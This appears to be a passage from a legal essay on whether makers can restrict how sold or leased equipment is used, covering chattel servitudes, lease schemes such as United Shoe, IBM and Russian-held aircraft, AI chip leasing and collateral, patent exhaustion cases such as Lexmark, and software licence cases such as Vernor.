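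Even a buyer with notice may owe nothing if the restriction has served its purpose. Thomsen (1959), in *Saturn Trading & Transportation Co. v. Boston Metals Corp*, dealt with a wrecked tanker that its owner had sold only for scrapping inside the continental United States. The second buyer, Boston Metals, paid $110,000 and resold the hulk to Belgian scrappers for $210,000. Thomsen found that Boston Metals had notice of the clause. But the seller had wanted the clause only to protect itself against a claim on its $50,000 bond to the US Maritime Administration, and Boston Metals had obtained the agency's permission for the Belgian sale. Because the seller had lost nothing, the court awarded it no damages. Thomsen added that the seller could have recovered its loss from Boston Metals if the agency had treated the sale as a breach of the seller's obligations. The seller's claim therefore depended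 on the government's interest and was limited to what the government might have charged the seller.

### Who pays for the searching

The main argument against servitudes on goods is the cost of finding out about them. Suppose one used lathe in a hundred carries a restriction and checking takes $300 of a buyer's time. Buyers of all hundred lathes have to check, so a single restriction costs $30,000 in searches, and the seller that imposed it pays none of this. Fagundes, reviewing Christina Mulligan's *The Cost of Personal Property Servitudes*, says this kind of argument helps explain why the law treats goods and land differently. Land changes hands less often than goods and usually costs more, so title searches are needed less often and are a small part of the price.

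Restrictions can also remain after the reasons for them are gone, which Van Houweling calls the problem of the future. A machine may still carry a ban that benefits a company dissolved years ago, leaving the machine's owner with nobody to buy a release from. Courts' older objection is to restraints on trade. West India wanted to keep the ship off West India's own ferry routes, and New York Bank Note openly paid for a monopoly. The Supreme Court later drew on common-law judges' dislike of resale restraints in *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, a patent case.

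Sellers still have good reasons for some restrictions, and Chafee tried to identify which. To enforce a restriction, an English landowner needs neighbouring land that benefits from it. Chafee suggested that a manufacturer's business could serve the same purpose, giving the manufacturer "a proprietary interest in the articles for the benefit of his business". That would cover the Kraft jars, since spoiled salad in labelled jars damages a brand, and surgical devices whose maker fears unsafe reuse. A ban on weapons work is harder to justify this way, because the people it benefits are not the maker's customers.

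Robinson went further than Chafee and argued that there is rarely a good reason to refuse to enforce these restrictions. Software licences already worked like servitudes in practice, and he thought they raised essentially the same policy questions as ordinary goods.

To reduce search costs, Klerman and Bechtold propose a searchable registry. A seller that failed to register a restriction could not enforce it against later owners. Donald Kochan, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2025, describes how technology such as QR codes and radio tags would link an object to its entry. Beneficiaries would have to keep their contact details up to date so that an owner could find them and buy a release. Klerman and Bechtold treat the registration and renewal fees as Pigouvian taxes, which make people pay for the costs they impose on others. In the lathe example, the maker would then pay something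 towards the $30,000.

Kochan adds that sellers have a reason to limit restrictions, because buyers pay less for restricted goods. But this holds only if buyers read the restriction; otherwise the price stays the same and the seller loses nothing by adding it. D'Onfro expects this outcome. She thinks that once courts allowed servitudes, they would become about as common as standard forms, because adding a term to a form is so cheap.

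Renewal fees could let weapons clauses lapse, because a restriction survives only if its beneficiary will pay to keep it. A maker protecting a price difference of $100,000 would renew every year, while a maker whose clause protects strangers from missiles would gain almost nothing by renewing and might stop paying. A government could pay the fee instead, or exempt such restrictions, but it would then need to decide which ones deserve the exemption.

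D'Onfro worries that courts are accepting servitudes without noticing. In the Tamko shingles cases, the lawyers argued about whether homeowners had agreed to the terms on the wrapper, but hardly anyone asked whether a manufacturer may attach terms to shingles at all. In *Park v. Hartman* (1907), a medicine manufacturer made the related argument that the wholesalers who bought its goods were its agents. The court replied that calling a buyer an agent was "to juggle with words". The Florida shingles ruling also rested on agency, but nobody raised that objection.

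She would have courts refuse to enforce such terms against later owners, however the seller labels them. If they won't, she would have them apply the stricter rules for land and let certain sellers pass goods on free of all restrictions, so that people can reuse them. She writes mainly about consumers but says that much of the argument also applies to businesses, especially small ones with little power over an essential supplier. The argument applies less well to a large company that buys a few machines a year with lawyers on both sides. Search costs are also small relative to the price of a turbine, and for the same reason ships are often among the exceptions.

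### Loans that follow the machine

The law does let one kind of private right follow goods to later owners. A bank that lends A the money for the lathe normally takes a security interest, which is a right to seize the lathe and sell it if A defaults. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, this right generally survives a sale to B unless the bank agreed to a sale free of it. The bank gives notice by filing a short statement in a state registry, and B takes the lathe subject to the bank's right even if B never checked the registry. Exceptions protect buyers of a seller's ordinary inventory, so someone who buys a new lathe from a dealer takes it free of any security interest the dealer gave its bank.

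The US registry is hard to search for second-hand machinery because states index filings by the debtor's name, not by the machine. The fourth owner of a lathe has to identify the earlier owners and search for each of them. The Cape Town Convention of 2001, a treaty that began with aircraft, indexes by object instead. Lenders and lessors register their interests online against an aircraft's serial number, and whoever registers first generally has priority. UNIDROIT (2017), the intergovernmental body behind the treaty, drafted an extension to mining, farming and construction equipment that also relies on the manufacturer's serial number, with extra details where the number is not unique. Factory lathes and AI servers fall outside these categories.

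A serial number is useful only while it stays attached to the right machine. In a case in the Southern District of Florida, a yacht secured a bank's $1 million loan to the president of the company that built it. Without telling the bank, the company gave the yacht a second identification number, obtained a second official number from the Coast Guard, documented it under a new name and sold it.

Lawmakers let security interests follow goods partly because these interests are uniform. A later buyer needs to know only that a debt exists and how much will clear it, and the interest ends when someone pays that amount. An end-use restriction can contain any terms, and payment ends it only if the maker agrees to a price.

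A maker might try to use Article 9 to enforce its restriction. The code's definition of a security interest includes one that secures performance of an obligation as well as payment. Suppose A agrees to pay $200,000 if the lathe ever makes weapons parts, whoever owns it by then, much as National Container did with its ferry. The maker takes a security interest in the lathe for that sum and files it. If B machines missile parts, A owes the money, and the maker could seize the lathe from B and sell it, returning anything above the debt. A judge might call this a servitude in disguise, or strike out the sum as a penalty. The maker would also have to renew its filing every five years. In practice, a careful B would see the filing and ask A to clear it, or buy another lathe.

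### The German rule

Under section 137 of the German Civil Code, a private agreement cannot remove or limit an owner's power to dispose of a transferable right, but a promise not to dispose of it still binds the person who made it. If A promises a lathe's maker never to resell it and then sells it to B, B becomes the owner and the maker can sue only A.

Section 137 concerns selling, so a ban on weapons work, which restricts use, meets a different obstacle, the *numerus clausus* or closed list of property rights. Parties may create only the rights on the list, and the German list includes servitudes of this kind for land but not for machines. *Fragmentation of Property Rights* explains the closed list as a way to prevent ownership from being split into too many pieces. According to D'Onfro, drafts of the latest American restatement of property law, an influential summary written by legal experts,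 now adopt the same principle. The German approach rules out useful servitudes along with useless ones, but it lets B's lawyer give an answer without reading a century of shipping cases.

### Can the maker stop B?

If B buys the lathe without knowing about the clause, the maker has no claim against it in any of these countries. If B does know, the maker still has no claim in Germany, leaving aside exceptional cases of deliberate harm. In England the maker could cite *De Mattos* and *Strathcona*, but it would have to prove that B actually knew of the restriction when it bought the lathe, and persuade a judge to give a seller with no remaining interest in the machine the protection those courts gave to charterers. It would probably fail. In the United States the maker would probably fail too, unless B had been close to the original sale, as Ross and Tri-Continental were.

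A voluntary registry in which makers listed their restrictions by serial number would change little unless a statute also made the entries binding. It would make B's knowledge of a restriction easier to prove, which helps with a claim for inducing breach. But notice was not enough in *Park v. Hartman*, because the court objected to the restriction itself.

With such a statute, B would have to obey a registered ban from the day it bought the lathe, and so would a bank that seized the lathe from B. The maker could get an injunction without proving that anyone knew about the ban. It would still have to find out that B was making missile parts, and a buyer who planned to make them could remove the serial number or take the lathe to a country without the statute. For AI servers, a binding entry would make clear that lenders that take them as collateral are bound by the restriction. It would do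 less about tenants, who never own or possess the servers and would have no reason to check the register.

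## Leasing equipment to control its use

A maker that leases a lathe instead of selling it keeps title, so it doesn't have to bind later owners. If the lessee sells the lathe anyway, the maker can generally recover it from the buyer, even if the buyer paid a fair price in good faith without knowing it was leased. If the maker had instead sold the lathe with a use restriction, the restriction usually wouldn't bind a later buyer who didn't know about it.

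Each user also deals with the maker directly. When A's lease ends, A returns the lathe and the next customer signs a new lease, so nobody has to remember to copy a flow-down clause. If A takes on missile work, the maker can end the lease and collect the lathe without proving that it lost money. American law generally lets the maker take the lathe back without a court order if it causes no breach of the peace.

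This control is expensive because the maker has to finance every machine, wait years for its money and accept that some machines will come back obsolete. Courts also judge a lease by its terms rather than its label. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a lease that A cannot cancel counts as a sale with a security interest if it lasts for the rest of the machine's economic life, or if A can buy the machine at the end for a token sum. The maker then has only a lender's rights in the lathe, and if it has not filed in the state registry, it can lose the lathe to a buyer or to A's other creditors.

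### United Shoe Machinery

United Shoe Machinery, an American company formed by merger in 1899, leased its most important machines and refused to sell them. The early leases generally ran for 17 years. Because factories did not own these machines, they could not resell them.

Some of the terms were effectively end-use clauses. One shoe-machinery lease, which the US Department of Justice reproduces, let the lessee use a machine only to make a patented type of reinforced insole. The insoles could go only into shoes that the lessee welted (stitched a strip of leather to the upper and insole) entirely on other machines leased from the same company. The lessee also had to buy its nails and other fastenings from the lessor at the lessor's prices. Under another of United's clauses, a factory that used a rival's machine for certain kinds of work could lose its right to all the United machines of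 that kind.

The government lost its first big case against these leases. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Company* (1918), the US Supreme Court held that the rule ending a patent holder's control over an article once it is sold does not apply to a genuine lease. By then Congress had passed the Clayton Act, which restricts leases that shut out a competitor's goods. The US Supreme Court (1922) relied on that Act to uphold an injunction against the restrictive clauses. The government had not complained about the leases as a whole, so United could go on refusing to sell its machines.

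By the early 1950s United supplied more than 75%, and probably 85%, of the demand for most shoe machinery, according to CaseBriefsCo's *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp*. Its leases kept it in contact with about 90% of all shoe factories. United's own staff repaired the machines at no separate charge, which made them well placed to check compliance with a use restriction. This arrangement also left little business for independent repair firms, and one lessee complained in *Hanover Shoe, Inc. v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation* that it had discouraged such firms from starting up.

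In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (1953), a federal district judge in Massachusetts ruled that United's leasing system had helped it monopolise the market. His decree, in the text held by the US Department of Justice, condemned the leases' ten-year term, bundled repairs and "full capacity" clause, which obliged a factory to give the leased machine all the suitable work it could handle. The decree also required United to offer for sale any type of machine it leased. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 1954, and a later order made United give up some of its models, in some cases along with every leased machine of that model.

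Blair and Boylston Herndon (2004), in *United Shoe Machinery Revisited*, found that United's practices were largely good for competition and did not deserve condemnation. Leasing let a small factory open without paying for its machines up front. Even if United's practices were good for competition, the company closely controlled how its customers used the machines.

### IBM

IBM leased its tabulating machines, which sorted and counted punched cards, on condition that customers used only IBM's cards. The Supreme Court struck down this condition in *International Business Machines Corporation v. United States* (1936). IBM had argued that bad cards would damage its machines and reputation. The Court answered that IBM could require cards of the right size, thickness and quality, whoever made them, but could not use its leases to reserve the card trade for itself.

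IBM continued to lease its machines and refuse to sell them, and in 1952 the government sued again. According to a later summary by the US Department of Justice, the complaint alleged that IBM charged a single price for rental and repair, limited how its machines could be used, and restricted customers from altering them or attaching other equipment.

Under the 1956 settlement of *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation*, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease. According to the industry journalist Hesh Wiener, its sale prices had to be reasonable compared with its rents, and it had to sell parts to outsiders who wanted to repair or upgrade its machines. IBM could not require buyers to get parts or maintenance from it, and it had to treat buyers and lessees alike when supplying maintenance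 manuals.

Wiener credits the decree with creating independent companies that leased, traded and maintained IBM equipment. The leasing companies bought machines from IBM and rented them to users who had no lease with IBM, which is roughly what a neocloud does with Nvidia's chips. Once IBM had to sell its machines, it could no longer choose every user or set every user's terms. In January 1996 a judge ended the 1956 decree for all but two IBM product families, according to IBM's *Federal court order terminates portion of 1956 consent decree* (1996). That July, IBM and the government agreed to phase out the rest over five years.

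### Leased aircraft in Russia

United and IBM could count on American courts to enforce their title. Western aircraft lessors lost that kind of legal support when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian airlines were then renting 515 jets, worth about $10 billion, from foreign firms, according to figures from the analytics firm Cirium reported by Rappler.

EU sanctions gave lessors until 28 March to end their existing Russian leases. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked its Russian customers on 26 February to fly its planes to France, Spain or Ireland, and over the next two weeks it terminated their leases. According to *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales's judgment in the insurance dispute that followed, AerCap recovered one plane that was undergoing maintenance in Taiwan and stopped another from leaving Turkey. It failed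 to hold a third in the Dominican Republic, and that plane flew back to Russia, but four days later it flew to Egypt and AerCap eventually recovered it. Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, said the country had lost 78 of the 1,367 aircraft in its fleet.

The Russian government then kept the rest in Russia. On 5 March its aviation agency advised airlines to stop flying foreign-registered leased planes abroad, because other countries might detain them. A ban on exporting aircraft took effect on 10 March. A law signed on 14 March let the agency certify the planes as airworthy itself, and airlines could soon add them to the Russian register without the owner's consent. Savelyev told senators that giving up the planes would leave the country "without aviation".

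Some lessees might have kept their promises if the state had let them. S7, Russia's largest private airline, took eight months to return two Boeing 737 MAX jets that it was not allowed to fly in Russia. Its former chief executive, Tatiana Fileva, said the government and other authorities decided which aircraft left the country.

Boeing and Airbus suspended their operations in Russia, and in March 2022 a Russian official said that Chinese suppliers were refusing to send parts, Fortune (2022) reported. Keeping the planes flying also made them less valuable to their owners, since a lessor needs complete maintenance records to lease a plane to anyone else. Re-registration limited where the planes could go, and even China and Turkey barred aircraft with dual registration, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

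The withdrawal of support did not stop the fleet, although many observers had expected it to within months. Airlines obtained Western parts through third countries, according to BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025*, and stripped some planes to repair others. Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni calculated in *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation* that the number of commercial aircraft in service fell 17% in 2022. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) identified at least 72 foreign-made planes that had malfunctioned after unauthorised firms repaired them with parts of unknown origin.

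The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025) reported that the Russian authorities counted 1,088 of 1,135 commercial aircraft as airworthy by late 2025. In their worst case, Russia would lose 339 aircraft over five years, 109 of them foreign-made. But airworthy planes are not always in service. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reported that about a fifth of the planes at the 11 largest airlines were out of service in June 2026, or nearly 30% excluding the state-controlled Aeroflot Group. Airlines with more of the newer Western models had the most trouble. In October 2026, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported that Moscow had proposed renting Vietnamese aircraft with crews.

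The owners mostly got money instead of their planes. In June 2025, after a five-month trial, Mr Justice Butcher ruled on claims for 147 aircraft and 16 engines insured for more than $4.5 billion (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, 2025). He held that the lessors had lost them on 10 March 2022, the day the export ban took effect, and that the insurers covering war risks had to pay. AerCap's share was more than $1 billion (Brick Court Chambers, *Judgment in US$1bn Russian Aircraft insurance litigation*, 2025).

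Part of the case depended on what kind of control the lessors still had over their aircraft. Broadly, "possessed" cover applied to aircraft that the owner had recovered or was recovering, and "contingent" cover applied to aircraft out on lease when the airline's own insurance did not pay. One lessor had told its insurers that it was "in the course of repossessing" its aircraft, but the judge put all the claims under contingent cover. A lessor could terminate a lease and demand its plane back and still be far from repossessing it.

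Russia also paid for some of the planes. In 2023, AerCap received $1.3 billion in settlements with Russian airlines and an insurer. By 2025, the airlines had settled claims on 204 of the 407 planes still at issue, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026), which also reported a draft plan to extend the special rules until the end of 2028. In May 2026, two insurers that had paid AerCap lost a London case to recover about $340 million (Corry, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*, 2026).

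Insurance suits an owner whose interest in the aircraft is financial. It would do much less for a lathe maker that leased its machines to keep them out of missile plants, because compensation wouldn't stop the lathes from being used to make missiles.

### Rented chips, leased chips and chips as collateral

Google comes closest to United's system with its TPUs (tensor processing units), the AI chips it designs for itself and its cloud customers and has rented out through its cloud service since 2018. Customers never have the chips on their premises, so Google keeps possession as well as title. It can therefore enforce its terms by suspending an account, whereas United had to retrieve the machine.

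Google's standard cloud terms in 2025 banned "high risk activities", defined as those where use or failure of the service could be expected to cause death, serious injury or severe damage. Weaponry was one example. Customers could not resell the service without permission, mine cryptocurrency without Google's written approval or break export-control law. These terms applied to Google's cloud generally, not just to TPUs. They relied mostly on export law to restrict location, but this matters less to Google when the chips sit in its own buildings than it would if customers held them.

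Google has begun to give up physical possession of its chips. News reports in November 2025 said it was discussing putting TPUs in customers' own data centres, with Meta as one candidate. If Google keeps title to these chips, it is in United's old position and has to rely on the customer, and on the courts where that customer operates, to get them back. If it sells them, as Anthropic's plan to buy a large number suggests it will, it is in the position of the lathe maker that sold to A.

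A hostile government would probably find leased chips easier to keep than leased aircraft, because chips don't need to travel abroad, where a lessor can seize them. Chips also become outdated much faster. A fifth of the planes at Russia's largest airlines were out of service after about four years. At its present pace, Nvidia would release four new generations of chips in that time. A government that kept a data centre running for two or three years would get much of the value of its chips.

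Where providers lease Nvidia chips, the owner is often a financier. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported a $20 billion plan for a special-purpose company to buy Nvidia processors and rent them for five years to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Such an owner wants to collect rent and then lease the equipment again or sell it, so equipment leases commonly forbid the lessee to move, sublet or alter the machines without consent. A limit on moving the chips could help a government that cares where they are, but the owner gains nothing by checking what the lessee computes on them. Five years may be most of a chip's economic life, in which case an American court might treat the lease as a loan.

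Many providers borrow against chips they own. CoreWeave has put chips into subsidiaries that borrow against both the hardware and the customer contracts that pay for it. One such loan, in 2023, was for $2.3 billion. Lenders restrict sales of the chips while the loan is outstanding, but after a default they want to sell to whoever pays most. A supplier's limit on resale would lower that price, so lenders have a reason to resist one. Nvidia's reported right to reclaim chips could conflict directly with a lender's claim on the same servers.

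## Patents and software licences

A lessor controls a machine by keeping title to it. Patents and copyrights might give a maker similar control over a machine it has sold, because a person can infringe them without having agreed to anything.

A US patent lets its holder stop anyone else from making, using, selling or importing the invention, usually until twenty years after the application. If B uses a patented lathe without permission, B infringes even if it has never heard of the maker. A court must award a successful patent holder at least a reasonable royalty, roughly what a willing user would have paid for permission. The maker would therefore collect a royalty even if it lost nothing when B machined missile parts, and it could ask the court to order B to stop.

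With that right, a maker could sell the lathe with permission for every use except weapons work and sue any later owner who used it for that. Lawyers call this a conditional sale. American courts have allowed this practice twice and ended it both times.

### From mimeographs to toner cartridges

The obstacle is exhaustion, the rule that an authorised sale ends a patent holder's power to control that item through the patent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Quanta Computer, Inc. v. LG Electronics, Inc.* (2008), Justice Thomas traced the rule to nineteenth-century disputes over capital equipment. Businesses had paid to use the Woodworth planing machine until its patent ran out, and the patent's owners then obtained an extension. The Court held in 1853 that the extension did not affect people who had bought the machine to use it. In 1873 the Court refused to enforce a limit on where buyers could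 use patented coffin lids.

A rival theory appeared in 1896, in a case about machines for fastening buttons to shoes. An appeals court reasoned that a patent holder who may keep an invention off the market must also be free to release it on any terms. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Henry v. A.B. Dick* (1912). The A.B. Dick Company sold mimeographs (stencil copying machines) under a licence that allowed their use only with the company's own ink, paper and other supplies. Henry knew about the restriction and sold ink to the owner of one of these machines. The Court held him liable for contributing to infringement, although he had promised A.B. Dick nothing. For the restriction to apply, the buyer only needed notice that the right to use the machine was limited.

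The Court overruled *A.B. Dick* five years later, in *Motion Picture Patents v. Universal Film* (1917). In that case, a plate on each film projector restricted it to films made under another of the same company's patents. The Court had noticed that patent holders were increasingly using such licences to control the market for unpatented supplies, and it held that a patent covers only the invention described in it.

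Patent holders could still limit the uses for which a licensed manufacturer sold its products. A group of patent owners licensed about fifty companies to make amplifiers for home radio, and granted exclusive rights over theatre equipment to Western Electric and an associated company. American Transformer had only a home licence, but it made amplifiers for General Talking Pictures to use in theatres, which both companies knew the licence did not cover. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court held, over Justice Black's dissent, that both had infringed, as though American Transformer had no licence. The amplifiers were a standard type that worked equally well at home, so the same sale would be lawful or unlawful depending on the use the two companies intended. The majority declined to say whether a notice on the product could bind an ordinary buyer.

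The Federal Circuit, which hears almost all US patent appeals, allowed conditional sales again in *Mallinckrodt, Inc. v. Medipart, Inc.* (1992). Mallinckrodt sold hospitals a device, marked "Single Use Only", that delivered a radioactive mist for lung scans. Hospitals sent used devices to Medipart, which had them irradiated, checked them for damage and leaks, added a new filter, tubing and mouthpiece, and sent them back. Nobody tested them for leftover germs or radioactivity. Mallinckrodt sued Medipart, which, like C in the lathe example, serviced equipment that belonged to someone else. The court held that a patent holder could enforce such a restriction by suing for infringement, provided the restriction was otherwise lawful and the buyer had clear notice of it.

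That remained the law for 25 years, though the *Quanta* decision weakened it. LG owned patents on ways of moving data inside a computer and licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used them. Under a separate agreement, Intel had to tell its customers that the licence did not cover computers combining Intel chips with other companies' parts. Quanta, a computer manufacturer, received this notice and combined the parts anyway. LG sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against it. Nothing in the licence limited Intel's right to sell to companies like Quanta, so the sales were authorised and exhausted LG's patents. The Court also rejected LG's argument that patents on methods are exempt from exhaustion, reasoning that patent lawyers could then avoid the rule by describing a machine as a process.

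The Supreme Court finally ruled on a patent holder's own conditional sales in a case brought by Lexmark, a printer company. Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at about 20% off to customers who agreed to use them once and not pass them on. A chip in each discounted cartridge stopped it from working after a refill. Other firms bought the empty cartridges, replaced the chips and refilled them, and Impression Products resold them. Lexmark sued Impression Products for patent infringement.

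In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), all eight justices who took part ruled against Lexmark on the cartridges it had sold in the United States. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "the sale terminates all patent rights to that item". He reasoned that an owner's right to use a thing comes from owning it, and that a patent adds only a power to exclude other people, which ends with the sale however the seller words its restrictions. Mann notes in *Opinion analysis* that Lexmark and its supporters had argued that modern industries depend on charging different prices for different uses. The justices were more concerned about buyers, and gave the example of a shop that restores and sells used cars, which could not work if the makers of thousands of parts kept patent rights in every car.

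The Federal Circuit had reasonably asked why a patent holder that can restrict a licensed manufacturer should have less control when it makes and sells the goods itself. The Supreme Court answered that a licence transfers rights rather than goods, so it does not limit anyone's ownership of goods. The Court also held that patent holders cannot avoid exhaustion by selling through a licensee, because a sale within the licence exhausts the patent just as the patent holder's own sale would.

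For the lathe maker, this means a licensed manufacturer cannot avoid exhaustion by making each buyer promise not to do weapons work. If the licence allowed sales only to civilian factories, though, a manufacturer that knowingly sold to a missile plant would infringe, and so would the plant. But once a civilian factory has properly bought the lathe, it can resell to B, and the patent holder has no claim against either.

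Seven of the eight justices applied the same rule to sales abroad, so a maker cannot keep its US patent rights in a machine by selling it overseas first. Justice Ginsburg dissented on this point, arguing that a foreign sale has nothing to do with the US patent system.

Other countries have not always agreed. In 1911 the Privy Council, deciding an Australian case about phonographs, held that a patent holder's conditions bound any buyer who knew of them when buying. Seven years earlier, an English court had refused to enforce the conditions set by Taddy, the tobacco manufacturer, which had no patent. In *Calidad v Seiko Epson* (2020), another dispute over refilled printer cartridges, Australia's highest court replaced the 1911 approach with exhaustion.

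### What Lexmark left to contract law

The Court said Lexmark's restrictions "may have been clear and enforceable under contract law" (quoted by LESI (2018), an international society of licensing professionals), but it did not decide whether they were valid contracts. It left that question to contract law, which in the United States is mostly state law. In *Quanta*, it likewise expressed no view on whether LG could have claimed contract damages. A maker can therefore still sue a buyer who signed, if state law allows, but only for contract remedies. Against later owners, it is left with claims such as inducing breach.

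Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) points out that the case illustrates the practical limits of contract. Lexmark probably did have a contract with its customers, because another appeals court held in 2005, in a dispute over the same discount scheme, that a customer could accept the terms by opening the box. But each customer had broken a promise about only one cartridge, and few companies will sue their own customers over a fifth of its price. The refillers were worth suing, but they had made no promise to Lexmark. A lathe maker could enforce its contract more easily, because it knows who A is and a $100,000 discount would justify a lawsuit.

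Rantanen, writing on a patent law blog, observed that the ruling left unanswered what role patents will play when a company licenses goods instead of selling them. If the customer paid once and kept the machine until it wore out, American courts would probably treat the deal as a sale even if the maker called it a "licence", as they do when such a deal is called a lease.

*Quanta* leaves a second way to restrict use after a sale. Selling a device exhausts the patents that the device substantially embodies, but not a separate patent on something else. Suppose a chip designer held a patent on a method of training AI models that worked equally well on a rival's chips. The designer's own chips would have many reasonable uses apart from that method, so selling them would probably not exhaust the patent, and the designer could license the method with a list of forbidden purposes. This would work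 as a general control only if every serious user needed the method and could not design around it. The designer would also have to find out what was running in other people's data centres.

### Selling the machine and licensing its code

Modern lathes run on control software, which is legally separate from the machine. The maker owns the copyright in the software, so it can sell the lathe outright while giving the buyer only permission to run the program. Nvidia does the same with its graphics cards, which need a driver, a program that lets the operating system use the chip. In an older licence for its GeForce consumer cards, Nvidia states that the hardware "is sold" and that the software "is not sold, and instead is only licensed".

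Copyright covers acts such as copying and distributing but, unlike a patent, gives no general right to control use. However, a computer copies a program into its working memory to run it, and American courts have treated this as copying that needs permission. Two defences in the US Copyright Act protect the owner of a copy. The first sale doctrine, copyright's version of exhaustion, lets the owner resell the copy. The essential step defence lets the owner make any further copies needed to run the program. Someone who holds a copy under licence, without owning it, has neither defence.

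If A owned the copy of the code in the lathe it sold to B, B now owns that copy and can run the lathe without anyone's permission. If A only had a licence to the code, B may infringe the copyright every time it switches the machine on.

The leading American decision on this is *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc* (2010), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Autodesk makes AutoCAD, a drafting program. An architecture firm with ten copies of an old version upgraded them for $495 each, when a new licence cost $3,750. The upgrade terms required the firm to destroy the old copies. Instead, the firm sold some of them, with the activation codes written on the boxes, to Timothy Vernor, who sold goods on eBay. Vernor had never installed the program or agreed to any licence. Autodesk repeatedly had eBay remove his listings, and he asked a court to declare that he was entitled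 to sell the copies.

The court held that a customer is a licensee rather than an owner if the copyright holder says it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable restrictions on use. Autodesk's terms did all three. They barred transfer without its consent, banned use outside the Western Hemisphere and prohibited commercial use of the cheaper educational copies. The architects had therefore never owned their copies and could not pass ownership to Vernor. His sales infringed Autodesk's copyright, and his customers would also infringe it when they installed the program.

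A.B. Dick wanted the same control over its mimeographs. In 1908 the Supreme Court refused to let a publisher control resale prices with a notice printed in its books, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished that case because the publisher had not claimed to have a licence agreement. Three clauses written by the seller can therefore decide whether a buyer owns the copy, and a seller that restricts its customers more is more likely to keep control. Vernor objected that buyers would have to trace the history of every copy to check that someone had once owned it, the same search-cost argument made against servitudes. The American Library Association warned that dealers in used computers might have to delete legitimate software before selling a machine. The judges called these serious points but considered themselves bound by earlier cases.

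Other courts give less weight to the wording of the licence. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the federal appeals court in New York held that a company owned its copies of some programs because it had paid a substantial sum for them and could keep using them forever, although the programmer held the copyright. The Ninth Circuit explained the different result by the lack of a written licence in *Krause*. The *Krause* factors would still help the buyer of a used lathe, because the seller paid one price for the machine and its code, could keep both forever, and could hardly hand over one without the other.

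Even under *Vernor*, the lathe maker may find it hard to enforce its most important restriction through copyright. Three months later the same court decided *MDY v. Blizzard*, about players of an online game who broke the rules by using software that played for them. The court held that the players were licensees who had broken their agreement but had not infringed copyright. Breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term limits the licence and the forbidden act involves one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights, such as copying. Otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. On that reasoning, a properly licensed owner that machines missile parts has broken a contract but has not infringed copyright. The maker's better argument would be that the breach ended the licence, so the owner infringed the next time it started the lathe.

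European law gives second owners more protection. In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012) the EU's Court of Justice considered Oracle's database software, which most customers downloaded under a licence described as non-transferable. UsedSoft traded in second-hand licences. The Court held that a company that provides a copy for a fee, with a right to use it indefinitely, has sold that copy, whatever the contract calls the deal. Oracle therefore could not stop resale, and the new buyer, as a lawful acquirer, could make the copies needed to run the program. The first customer had to make its own copy unusable, and could not split a block of user licences to sell the surplus. A lathe sold in Germany with its control code built in is an easier case than a download, since A physically transfers the code with the machine. The ruling does not cover subscriptions or genuine rentals, which gives sellers a reason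 to prefer them.

Vendors differ on whether software licences pass to later owners of used equipment. IBM's licence for machine code, the built-in software that makes its computers work, has long allowed an owner to pass the code on with the machine it came in. The network equipment maker Cisco has generally refused to let software licences follow used hardware, and expects a second owner to buy a new one. A policy like Cisco's lets the maker collect a fee on each resale and refuse a buyer it dislikes, much like the consent clause on the lathe. A could ignore that clause when it sold the lathe, but B cannot so easily ignore a missing licence if it wants updates.

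### Copyright against independent repairers

The same theory of copying could make repair technicians liable. MAI made computers and licensed the software that ran them. Peak, an independent company, repaired MAI machines, and its technicians had to switch them on to do so. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993) the Ninth Circuit held that switching on a machine loaded MAI's program into memory and so made an infringing copy, because the customers were only licensees and could not authorise it. In a second case the court applied the same rule to another repair firm, except where the manufacturer had sold its software outright. Those customers owned their copies, so technicians could turn on their computers without infringing. Whether C broke the law by starting A's machine therefore depended on a contract that C had never seen.

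In 1998 Congress added section 117(c) to the Copyright Act. The section lets the owner or lessee of a machine copy a program, or authorise a technician to copy it, by switching the machine on for maintenance or repair. The machine must lawfully contain an authorised copy. The new copy must serve no other purpose, and the technician must destroy it when the work is finished. The section protects owners and lessees of the machine even if they only license the software. If the machine doesn't need a program in order to start, the section allows the automatic copying of that program when the machine is switched on, but no other use of it. Makers often put their diagnostic tools in such programs.

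*Storage Technology v. Custom Hardware* (2005) tested this limit on a large industrial machine, an automated library that stores and retrieves tape cartridges for data centres. Custom Hardware, an independent repair firm, bypassed a password to read the error messages that the machine's maintenance code produced. The manufacturer obtained an injunction, but the Federal Circuit overturned it two to one. The majority thought section 117(c) probably protected the firm, because the maintenance code was so entangled with the operating code that the machine could not start without loading both. A manufacturer could avoid this result by keeping its diagnostic software separate from the operating code, or on a technician's laptop.

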